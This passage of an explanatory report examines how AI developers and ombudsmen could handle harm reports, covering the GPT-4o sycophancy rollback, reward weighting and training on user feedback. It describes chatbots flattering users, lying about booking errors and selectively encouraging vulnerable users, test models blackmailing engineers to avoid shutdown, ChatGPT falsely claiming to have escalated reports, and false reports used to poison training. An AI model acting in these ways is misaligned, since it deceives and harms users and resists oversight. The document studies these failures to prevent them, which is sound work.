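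The service also publishes results for individual firms, except those with few complaints. Journalists and consumer groups use its data to pressure companies. In November, the consumer group Which? drew attention to home insurance because the Ombudsman had sided with customers in more than half of those disputes (Visavadia (2026), in *Ombudsman backs consumers in over half of home insurance claims*). A low share of lost cases can be a sign of fair treatment, because an insurer that pays good claims promptly leaves mainly bad ones for the Ombudsman, but the number of complaints matters as well.

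Doe could not have used a service like this, even if it had covered AI companies. With some exceptions, the Ombudsman hears complaints only from a firm's customers, and OpenAI's customer was her stalker. An AI ombudsman would have to accept complaints from anyone a user has targeted, and from relatives of a person too ill to complain or to agree to someone complaining for them.

### Reform of the Financial Ombudsman

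The government thinks the Ombudsman has sometimes made rules when it was only supposed to settle disputes. If it decides that one bank should have questioned a customer's unusual payment, every bank may feel obliged to question similar payments. A minister told Parliament that, in a small minority of cases, the Ombudsman's decisions "have the effect of setting minimum standards for firms" (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 contributions to the Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] 2026-27*). Firms also have no formal right of appeal, and the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the reforms won't give them one.

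HM Treasury's *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* sets out the government's plan. A firm that had followed the relevant rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the industry's main regulator, would automatically count as having acted fairly. The Ombudsman would have to consult the FCA where the rules were ambiguous or a case had consequences for the whole industry. Customers would generally have ten years to bring a complaint. The bill containing these changes had passed the House of Lords and was at committee stage in the Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

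Since 1 October, the Financial Ombudsman Service has been able to dismiss complaints better suited to a court or the police, and those involving no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience (Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026)). Next year it will add a registration stage so that caseworkers receive only complaints that are in scope and ready to investigate, according to its *Modernising the Redress System* (2026).

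These limits make sense for bank charges, but an AI ombudsman should be wary of copying the one about the police. Doe had gone to the police, but she still needed someone to decide whether OpenAI should have restricted an account. A detective can investigate the stalker without examining how the company handled her report.

### The American complaint database

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, began taking complaints in 2011. It forwards each one to the company, which generally has 15 days to respond and up to 60 in harder cases. The CFPB doesn't decide who is right, so its process costs much less per complaint than an ombudsman's investigation. It publishes the complaints in a database, and in 2015 it began to include customers' own accounts of what happened, if they agreed.

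There is some evidence that publishing complaints puts pressure on companies. The economists Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that lenders with more mortgage complaints lost more applications after the Bureau published the complaints. Losing business gives a lender a reason to treat people better, but it doesn't prove that the lender did.

In February 2025 the Trump administration told staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop most of their work, and it later tried to dismiss most of them, which led to a long court fight. Complaints kept arriving, including nearly five million about credit reports in 2025 (Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*). The Bureau then made filing harder. Since early 2026, people have had to click through three extra pages before they can complain, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint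 Database* (2026). Those complaining about a credit report must also declare that they have already disputed the error with the credit reporting company. In June 2026 the Bureau announced further changes, saying that abuse and unprecedented volume had undermined the complaint system (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026)).

On 14 August the CFPB stopped publishing customers' accounts of what happened and the accompanying charts. It called the accounts one-sided and unverified, and said that publishing them did little good (CFPB, 2026). AFSA, a lenders' association, agreed, arguing in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that "a complaint is a claim, not a finding." The NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replied in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that the public was losing information it needed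 to hold companies to account. The database still shows the type of problem, the company's response and whether the response came on time, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*.

Categories count only the problems somebody has already thought of, so the written accounts are useful even though, as the lenders say, nobody has checked them. In March 2025 a complaint form about chatbots is unlikely to have had a box for "told my son to stop taking his medication", and people spotted that pattern by reading what families had written. But stories about delusions and stalking are far more private than stories about credit cards, and removing a name may not hide who wrote them. A public database for AI complaints should probably publish the number of complaints about each company and its response times, and let only vetted researchers read the accounts.

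Britain has dealt with mass complaints more precisely. In April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman began to charge professional representatives, such as claims companies, who had been sending in large numbers of cases. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18% in a year, though the end of a rush of car loan claims may explain part of that fall. Individuals can still complain for free, whereas the American hurdles slow everyone down.

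### What an ombudsman for AI developers would need

An AI ombudsman could do little without the chat logs. A user can consent to the ombudsman reading his conversations, but when the complaint comes from someone he has targeted, the law would have to require the company to hand over the logs. An outside body would be particularly useful in such cases, because it could read conversations that the complainant isn't allowed to see and tell her whether the company handled her report properly. It should also be able to order the company to preserve the logs as soon as a complaint arrives.

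The ombudsman would need engineers as well as lawyers, and more access to the developer's models than the public chatbot provides. Suppose a developer promises that its model now gives the dangerous insulin answer less than once in 1,000 tries. To be 95% confident of that, the ombudsman's staff would have to ask the question about 3,000 times without getting the dangerous answer once. They would also need a copy of the old model to confirm what went wrong.

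The hardest question is whether an ombudsman should be able to order a change to the product. The Financial Ombudsman can make a bank remedy one customer's complaint, but it can't change the terms of everyone's account. A remedy for one chatbot user would leave the fault in place for everyone else.

However, one complaint is a poor basis for deciding how a model should treat hundreds of millions of people. An ombudsman who had just read about a woman in hospital might order the developer to stop its chatbot from ever discussing insulin doses. Other people with diabetes, who had no part in the case, would then lose help they rely on. It would be better to divide the job between the ombudsman and a regulator. The ombudsman could order a remedy for the complainant and require the developer to test for the fault and report back by a fixed date. If the fault was widespread, she would refer it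 to a regulator with the power to order a change, much as the British bill would have the Ombudsman refer wider questions to the FCA. In the EU, the AI Office could take such referrals about the most powerful models, but many countries have no obvious regulator for this.

### Who has proposed one

In 2022 researchers suggested an AI ombudsman who would settle disputes and keep a public record of incidents, so that developers could learn from each other's mistakes (Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022)). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed one similar to the Financial Ombudsman, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues*. In Australia the consumer group CHOICE backs a digital ombudsman whose work would include complaints about harm from AI systems. In March 2026 Boris Chernyshov,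 a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, proposed to the government an ombudsman who would hear complaints about decisions made with AI and help to settle disputes before they reached court, reports www1.ru's *Ombudsmen v sfere II mozet poiavitsia v Rossii* (2026).

None of these proposals seems to have produced a working body. Tech Policy Press' *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* describes a more modest option, a hotline for complaints about AI run by American state attorneys general. The hotline would need fewer new powers because attorneys general can already sue. But like the FTC, it could collect thousands of reports without resolving any of them.

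The Oversight Board would like to work with AI companies. It tested ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Meta and Google, for its July report on political speech, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. It is also preparing guidance on chatbots for teenagers (Oversight Board's *Governing Chatbots for 13* (2026)). A co-chair described talks with other companies as "really preliminary" in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, and as of July no other company had publicly shown interest. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* summarises Engadget's reporting that Meta has so far declined to let the Board take on outside work.

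### Objections to an AI ombudsman

The largest AI developers could easily share the cost of an ombudsman. At current volumes, the Financial Ombudsman's fees and levy come to roughly £1,100 a case. AI cases would surely cost more, since somebody may have to read a conversation as long as Brooks's, but even at five times the price, 5,000 cases a year would cost about £27 million. A companion-app company with a dozen employees couldn't afford many such cases, so the levy should depend on a company's size.

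Complainants' use of AI could push the cost up further. From a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimates that AI probably contributed to as many as 35% of the responses it gets to its initial assessments (Regulation Tomorrow). The Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* reports that some people have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages full of errors. In some of the sampled cases, though, AI may have helped people argue more clearly. A page limit would deal with the worst submissions, as long as staff could waive it for someone with a lot of evidence.

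Capture is a more serious problem, because a body that depends on the companies it judges may go easy on them. Meta pays for the Oversight Board and chose many of its first members, although the Board now recruits its own. Meta gave the Board more money in May 2026 but was not obliged to. Banks pay for the Financial Ombudsman too, but they can't withhold the money if they dislike a decision, and the FCA appoints the chair with the Treasury's approval (FCA's *Liam Coleman appointed as chair of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026)). An AI ombudsman could therefore take the industry's money safely if the payments were compulsory and the companies had no say in appointments.

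That protects it from companies, but not from a government that wants to weaken it. The American CFPB still maintains its complaint database, as Congress required, but no law required it to publish customers' accounts, so its new leaders could end that with a press release (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026)). Legislators who create an AI ombudsman should write its most important duties into the law, including publication of results by company.

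An ombudsman would also be too slow for emergencies. The father whose daughter isn't eating can't wait three months, or even three days. The company has to handle urgent danger itself, and the ombudsman can examine afterwards whether it did so. The power to make temporary orders would help in cases like Doe's, where the danger lasted for months. The ombudsman could have ordered OpenAI to restrict the man's account during the investigation, and lifted the restriction if the logs didn't support her complaint.

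The worry about vague standards is partly right. The government thinks that "fair and reasonable" gives the Ombudsman too much freedom, even though banks have detailed rules on lending, fraud and advice. Far fewer rules cover what a chatbot should say to a man who thinks he has made a great discovery, so an ombudsman who had to invent them case by case would be making policy with little guidance.

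She could avoid most of this by starting with procedure. She can decide whether the company read the report, kept the logs, looked at the right conversations and sent a reasoned answer on time without a theory of how chatbots should behave. Brooks would have won on the emails alone, since nobody at OpenAI had answered what he wrote. Her decisions on these questions should bind the company. The rulings of the EU's dispute bodies for online platforms are not binding, and one of those bodies, which received more than 24,000 disputes in a year, is still pressing platforms to tell it whether they have carried out its decisions (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026)).

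## GPT-4o and the risk of training on user feedback

An ombudsman can order a developer to answer a complaint, but the developer still has to repair the model. Training it automatically on harm reports would be convenient but risky. Chatbot companies already collect huge numbers of ratings from users and train on some of them, so they could add harm reports to the same process. But when OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT in April 2025, it had to withdraw the update within days.

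### An update that test users preferred

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For its spring update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

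OpenAI also has people chat with each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had only the unease of a few experts to weigh against HH's good numbers, and they relied on the numbers.

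OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later and was more specific. The update had combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI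 called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it without the training records.

Restoring the old version, from March, didn't solve the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors. The puzzling emails to Altman had arrived in March, before HH existed, and Brooks's delusions came in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

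The users who got HH withdrawn were the ones who found its flattery ridiculous. People who believed the flattery had no reason to complain.

### How a reward changes a model

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, software scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of rounds, these small adjustments add up to general tendencies that also appear in conversations outside training.

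The total score usually combines several rewards, and their relative weights can determine which reply scores highest. Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a restaurant. An honest reply scores 8 for quality and 3 for popularity with users, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 7. If popularity counts a quarter as much as quality, the honest reply wins by 8.75 to 7.75. If both count equally, the flattering reply wins by 13 to 11. An engineer who raises the weight on popularity can therefore reward flattery without intending to.

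Users can't rate every reply a chatbot generates during training, so developers train a second model to predict the feedback users would have given. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart emoji, which users of Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in 1,000. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

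| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes appeared because users often give a heart at the end of a friendly chat. The predictor learned that messages with "bye" get more hearts, and the chatbot learned to say it, sometimes repeatedly to users who had not finished talking. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, and filtering such cases out of the predictor's training data barely helped. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where flattery is probably most dangerous.

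Meta's later work relied less on users' clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies, because the team found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. In comparisons based on users' conversations, the predictor rated version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, but when real users got it, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored better with the predictor than with people. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning.

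That check can catch a model that exploits the predictor's errors, but not one that harms people while pleasing them. Meta was training these characters to be engaging, and a character that keeps a delusional man talking all night does well by that measure.

Developers still have reasons to use ratings. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and paid annotators may not want what ordinary users want. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only among replies that already score well on helpfulness, so that popularity can't make up for an unhelpful reply.

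### One harm report against 125 thumbs-up

Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for each harm report. Per million replies, a flattering model gets 50,000 thumbs-up and 100 harm reports, and a plainer model gets 40,000 thumbs-up and 20 harm reports. If each report cancels one thumbs-up, the flattering model scores 49,900 and the plainer model scores 39,980. The flattering model has 10,000 more thumbs-up and 80 more reports, so the plainer model scores higher only if each report cancels more than 125 thumbs-up (10,000 ÷ 80).

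Most people would agree that a stay in a psychiatric ward matters more than 125 thumbs-up, so a weight above 125 for each report seems easy to defend. The weight should also account for harmed people who never report. If one harmed person in 50 writes in, the 80 extra reports represent 4,000 extra harmed people. A developer who thinks each harmed person outweighs 125 thumbs-up should then count each report as more than 6,250.

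Even this works only if both models' users are equally likely to report harm. Suppose the flattering model harms 2,000 people per million replies, but only one in 100 complains because they like it so much. The plainer model harms 200, and one in ten complains. Each model gets 20 reports, so the penalties cancel out and the flattering model scores higher however heavily reports are weighted. Some of the people it harmed may also have given it a thumbs-up. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, users protested that its successor seemed cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the old model every day, according to Fortune (2026).

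Short tests add another bias, because users may take longer to recognise harm. Meta's A/B tests of its characters lasted seven days, and Brooks took about three weeks to realise something was wrong. If only 5% of harm reports arrive during a one-week test, the developer in the example would see five reports about the flattering model and one about the plainer model. If the two models were equally harmful, the flattering one would still receive at least five of the six reports by chance about 11% of the time (7 in 64). The difference of 10,000 thumbs-up would already be unmistakable by the end of the test.

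It's also hard to tell which replies to penalise. A thumbs-up applies to one message, but the father's report concerns four months of messages. If the developer penalises all of them, the model may learn to avoid talking about food. If the developer penalises only the last one, it will miss the earlier replies that led to it.

For these reasons, a developer should make performance on tests of serious harm a condition of release, rather than combining it with user ratings in one score. A model that does worse on those tests should not be released, however many thumbs-up it gets. OpenAI moved in this direction after withdrawing HH, when it promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good.

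### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Six months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation that training on approval could teach chatbots to do much worse than flatter users. The researchers trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist to people who wanted to use drugs or steal, and it learned to encourage the ones who would rate it highly for doing so.

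In the most worrying result, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in what they wrote about themselves, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed this because they don't imitate the users it exploited.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training data, which made up as much as three-quarters of the data in some runs. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the models' scores on safety tests, so the models looked safer than they were. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of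 their trips instead.

These are old experiments on models far weaker than today's, and the simulated users were more uniform than real people. Han and colleagues later found much milder effects with real users, perhaps because the researchers gave helpfulness and safety far more weight than hearts. But averages can't rule out targeted harm, because a model that behaves well with 98% of users will have excellent averages. Harm reports are valuable because they come from, or concern, the few people the model treats badly.

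### From a report to a repaired model

A developer can respond to a confirmed report by changing the model's instructions, its filters, its tests or its training. The table starts with the fastest change. The times are rough estimates.

| Change | Time needed | Possible side effects | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction or filter | Hours to a day | Worse answers to harmless questions | Rerun the reported conversation, along with harmless ones on the same subject |
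| Regression test | A day or two | None for users, but engineers may train the model to pass the test | Make sure that the faulty model fails it |
| Classifier that spots the problem in live conversations | Days to weeks | False alarms and more monitoring | Have people read samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations |
| New training examples | Weeks | Needless refusals or changes in unrelated behaviour | Test on cases left out of the training, then release to a few users first |
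| Changed specification | Months | Changes for every user | Audit many kinds of conversation and follow reports for months |

OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt was a quick fix that reduced the flattery while engineers prepared to restore the old version. Within hours of hearing from the woman with diabetes, a developer could similarly instruct its chatbot to stop giving insulin doses. But thousands of other people with diabetes would lose answers that may have been correct, so the instruction should have an expiry date. By that date, someone must either replace it with a proper repair or justify keeping it.

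Staff should write a regression test before anyone attempts to repair the model. For the insulin case, the test would contain the woman's question and a few dozen rewordings of it, each asked many times because the dangerous answer appears only occasionally. For a case like Brooks's, engineers can load the conversation up to a certain point and examine the new model's next reply. They should do this at several points, because a new model may well recover from a conversation that has already become absurd but fail to notice the early steps towards it, or the reverse. They also need simulated users, because a better model would have steered the conversation away from the recorded one.

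After HH, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks. These are close to regression tests, though OpenAI's account doesn't describe building them from individual users' reports. A large collection of such tests will produce false alarms. If each of 1,000 tests has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, about ten will fail for a model with nothing wrong. Staff should rerun those ten with more samples before blocking a launch, and should not delete them as unreliable.

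A classifier can protect users while the underlying fault remains, for example by sending risky conversations to a more cautious model. Staff need to read some of the conversations it didn't flag, because any it missed will be among them.

New training examples can work very well for narrow faults. Meta's characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. Nie and colleagues collected these failures from live conversations, trained on corrected versions, and cut the failure rate on a set of hard cases from 75% to 1.5%. Training can take only a day or two, as one run by Han and colleagues did on 256 chips. Collecting examples and testing the result take longer, and Meta released its eight public versions over about nine months. Side effects can last for a version or two. In Meta's internal tests, two early versions wrongly refused more than 30% of the time, and Meta had to correct this in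 later versions.

The specification is the document that describes how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Changing it makes sense when a report shows that it is wrong or doesn't cover the situation. Changing it would not have prevented HH, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The training had rewarded other behavior, and no test had checked whether the resulting model followed the Model Spec.

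Researchers are also looking for better ways to learn from how people use models. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies the corrections people make to a chatbot's drafts. An edit contains more information than a thumbs-down because it includes the answer the user wanted. However, later users may not want the same things as the people who made the edits. For example, a nurse's corrections to an answer about insulin could be right for other nurses but dangerous for patients.

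*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that store lessons from finished tasks in a memory, while the model itself stays unchanged. In its simplest condition, the agent learns only whether the task left the right entries in a database. This could correct a booking agent very quickly. It suits harm reports less well, because the experiment supplies a correct verdict after each task, and a developer usually has to investigate a harm report before reaching one.

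### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that training a model on examples made from every confirmed report would correct its behavior in the reported conversations but leave much of the fault in place.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different problem. In fictional test scenarios, older Claude models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented cases that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

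These scores looked excellent, but training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because the developer loses a working test and gains little safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had not trained on such cases.

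Training on conversations that were nothing like the tests worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

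The experiments used Anthropic's older models and tested how an AI itself behaves in dramatic fictional situations, so their lesson may not apply to flattery or medical advice. But they are the best available evidence on how far a correction carries over to new cases. They suggest that a developer that fixes reported failures one by one could pass all of its regression tests while users keep getting hurt in slightly different conversations.

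Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on narrow faults, such as when a particular trick gets round a model's rules. If a chatbot gives wrong insulin doses because it confuses two units, a few hundred corrected examples may be enough. But encouraging a man to believe he has invented a tractor beam is probably part of a broader fault. Training the model to be sceptical about tractor beams would not help a woman who thinks her neighbours are sending her messages through the radio.

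Staff often can't tell in advance which kind of fault they have, but they can test for it. Suppose a developer has 60 confirmed reports of a model encouraging delusions. Engineers could use 40 to work out the cause and write training examples, and set aside the other 20 for testing. If the repaired model does well on the 40 but still fails on the 20, it has learned particular answers rather than the reason behind them. The test reports should cover different beliefs and different kinds of people. A separate team should keep them, since engineers under pressure to release a model will be tempted to look. Once engineers have trained the model on a case, that case is a poor test of how the model treats new ones.

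The reason given for the corrections also has to be right. The rule "never agree with unusual ideas" would explain all 60 corrections, but it would make the model useless to a scientist. A better lesson is that a caring friend checks an extraordinary claim with the person who makes it and notices when that person has stopped sleeping. Clinicians should help write such lessons, and people who have recovered from delusions could say which replies might have reached them.

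Staff then need to monitor new reports to see whether the fix worked in real use, as with corrective and preventive action on medical devices.

### Consent and private details

When people report a problem, the developer may be able to train on the data they send. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they then press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on its business customers' data by default, but it may do so when they send feedback or report a bug. When users of its consumer products submit a rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

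This arrangement is reasonable for a complaint about a clumsy poem, but not for someone reporting a suicide attempt, who wants help and may not notice that she is also donating her conversation. A reporting form should ask separately whether the company may investigate the conversation, keep it as a test, and train on it. Refusing the last two should not slow the investigation. The form should also let her decide later, because people in distress can't be expected to weigh these choices.

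Reports about other people are harder. In Doe's case, the conversations were her stalker's but were full of her name and alleged faults, so neither could consent for the other. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so developers shouldn't train on these conversations at all. Meta uses software to keep identifying details out of the conversations it trains on, according to Nie and colleagues. But removing names wouldn't be enough here, because the stalker could still be identified as the man who sent out scored psychological reports about a former girlfriend while promoting a cure for sleep apnea.

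A developer can usually learn from a report without training on it. Staff can work out what went wrong and write new conversations with the same fault but different people, jobs and events. Kutasov and colleagues also got good results with invented advice conversations. The original is more useful as a regression test, where exact wording matters, and a small team can keep it under restricted access. If the reporter later changes her mind, the company can delete the test in minutes, but it is very hard to remove one conversation's influence from a trained model.

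### False reports that aim to change the model

Someone might send false reports to change what the chatbot tells other people. A supplement company could complain that the chatbot's warnings about its pills caused panic attacks, or a political group could report every answer it disagrees with as harmful. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings could change what small test models told everyone.

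Automatic training on harm reports looks even worse if people file false ones, because the more weight a developer gives each report to make up for unreported harm, the fewer false reports a group needs to sway the training. If each report counts as much as 125 thumbs-up, the group would need 80 false reports to cancel the flattering model's lead of 10,000 thumbs-up. At a weight of 6,250, which accounts for all the people who never report, it would need two.

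Developers can avoid this by keeping reports out of the reward and having people decide what action each one justifies. A single credible report is enough to open an investigation, and one confirmed case of serious harm can justify a repair. Unconfirmed reports should not change the model's training, no matter how many there are or how angry the senders are. Staff should check the logs first, and someone with relevant expertise should approve any new training examples. For the supplement company's complaint, that person should be a doctor or pharmacist, who would know whether the warnings were accurate.

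Staff shouldn't assume that coordinated reports are false, though. If 50 members of a support group send similarly worded reports in the same week, they may have shared a template after discovering that the same thing had happened to all of them. Staff can usually use the logs to tell whether the reports are false, as with malicious reports about users. One sign of a false campaign is a group of new accounts that each asked one leading question and reported the answer a minute later.

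## A reporting process for an AI developer, step by step

No AI developer seems to have published a test of a complete process for harm reports, from receiving them to learning from them. The cases at OpenAI, X, Meta and Philips show which failures a process must prevent, and the rules for banks, online platforms and medical devices include some steps it can use. The deadlines and staff numbers that follow are mostly judgement.

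### Receiving a report

A developer needs one public reporting page that anybody can use without an account, because Doe and the teacher were not the users, and relatives often recognise a delusion before the person who has it. People should also be able to email or phone, and whoever takes the message should enter it in the same system. Doe wrote to three OpenAI addresses, but her report doesn't seem to have reached anyone who knew about the weapons flag.

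Every reporter should get a case number immediately. Researchers posing as 13-year-old Mimi filed 20 reports and received only one email, which didn't identify the report it was about. The number should open a page where the reporter can follow the case and add evidence. This would also help a woman whose stalker may be reading her email. Recommending such a page is a judgement based partly on security research. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that researchers be able to report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces the problem. They note that many companies offer only an email address.

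When a user tells the chatbot that something should be reported, it should give them the real reporting form. It could draft the report from the conversation, but the user should submit it, and the confirmation should come from the reporting system. The chatbot must never claim to have escalated anything itself. ChatGPT made such claims in the conversations that Adler studied.

Software should then link the report to any others about the same account, conversation or person. Linking reports in this way might have exposed the recruiter's hijacked Facebook account much sooner. Staff can investigate linked reports as one case, but they should still reply to each reporter.

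### What to ask on the form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard "AI flaw report" for outside researchers who find faults in AI systems. The report borrows from software security, where researchers have long reported security flaws to the companies that can fix them. The table takes the fields that Longpre and Appel describe and adapts them to a form for the public.

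| Field in the AI flaw report | What a harm report form should ask | What the company should fill in |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which app or chatbot was it? ("Not sure" is an acceptable answer) | The exact version of the model |
| Timestamps | Roughly when did it happen? | Exact times from the logs |
| Description of the flaw | What happened, and to whom? | A summary that the reporter can correct |
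| How to reproduce it | Do you have screenshots or a link? (optional) | The conversation, if the company holds it |
| Policies violated | Nothing | The rules that apply, if any |
| Tags for setting priorities | Is anyone in danger now? Has anyone been in hospital? Is the person under 18? | The severity level |
| How often the bad output appears | Nothing | The result of repeated tests |
| No equivalent | How are you connected to the person harmed? How can we contact you safely? | Links to related reports |

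The public form should have only two compulsory questions, about what happened and how the developer can reply. A researcher can fill in the whole flaw report, but the father with his daughter's laptop can't reproduce four months of conversation or name the policy that ChatGPT broke. The Canadian research on cybercrime suggests that effort puts people off reporting, so each extra compulsory question probably reduces the number of reports. Requiring only two answers is a judgement, and a developer could easily test it by giving half of its users a longer form.

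### Sharing flaws between developers

A fault in one model often exists in others. Suppose the researcher who posed as a 13-year-old finds a wording that gets advice on hiding self-harm from one company's chatbot, and the same wording works on chatbots from four other companies. If she tells only the first company, the other four chatbots stay dangerous. Longpre and colleagues propose a Disclosure Coordination Center. She would send one report to the center, which would pass it to every affected developer and, where relevant, to app makers, companies that host models and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later. For a sensitive flaw, the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time to fix it.

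They also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can otherwise deter people from looking for flaws. And they want companies that already pay outsiders for finding security holes to pay them for finding safety flaws too.

Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, particularly ones that could help people make biological weapons. When Google expanded its rewards for security flaws in AI products in 2025, it excluded harmful content and told people to report it through the ordinary feedback buttons. It isn't clear whether any leading developer accepts the standard flaw report, and a shared center still seems to be only a proposal. The paper's 34 authors include people from Google and Microsoft but none from OpenAI, Anthropic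 or Meta, and their participation doesn't commit their employers to its proposals.

Even experts with good evidence can struggle to get their reports taken seriously. OpenAI at first dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times. Some of these flaws gave access to ChatGPT users' chat logs, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. OpenAI replied that it takes every report seriously and acts on researchers' findings immediately. Similar flaws could expose a database of harm reports, which would contain details of suicide attempts, stalkers' names and victims' addresses, so only the people working on a case should have access.

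The flaw-report proposal is designed to get faults fixed, so it doesn't help an injured person get an answer or a remedy. A developer that receives a harm report could send the center a description of the fault and leave out everything about the person.

### Four severity levels

Reviewers should sort reports by how bad the harm is, how soon it could happen and whether anyone can undo it. The reporter's tone and the number of follow-up emails shouldn't count.

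| Level | Example | First reply from a person | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone may die or be badly hurt within days | A father writes that his daughter has stopped eating and that a chatbot is helping her hide it | 1 hour | 24 hours |
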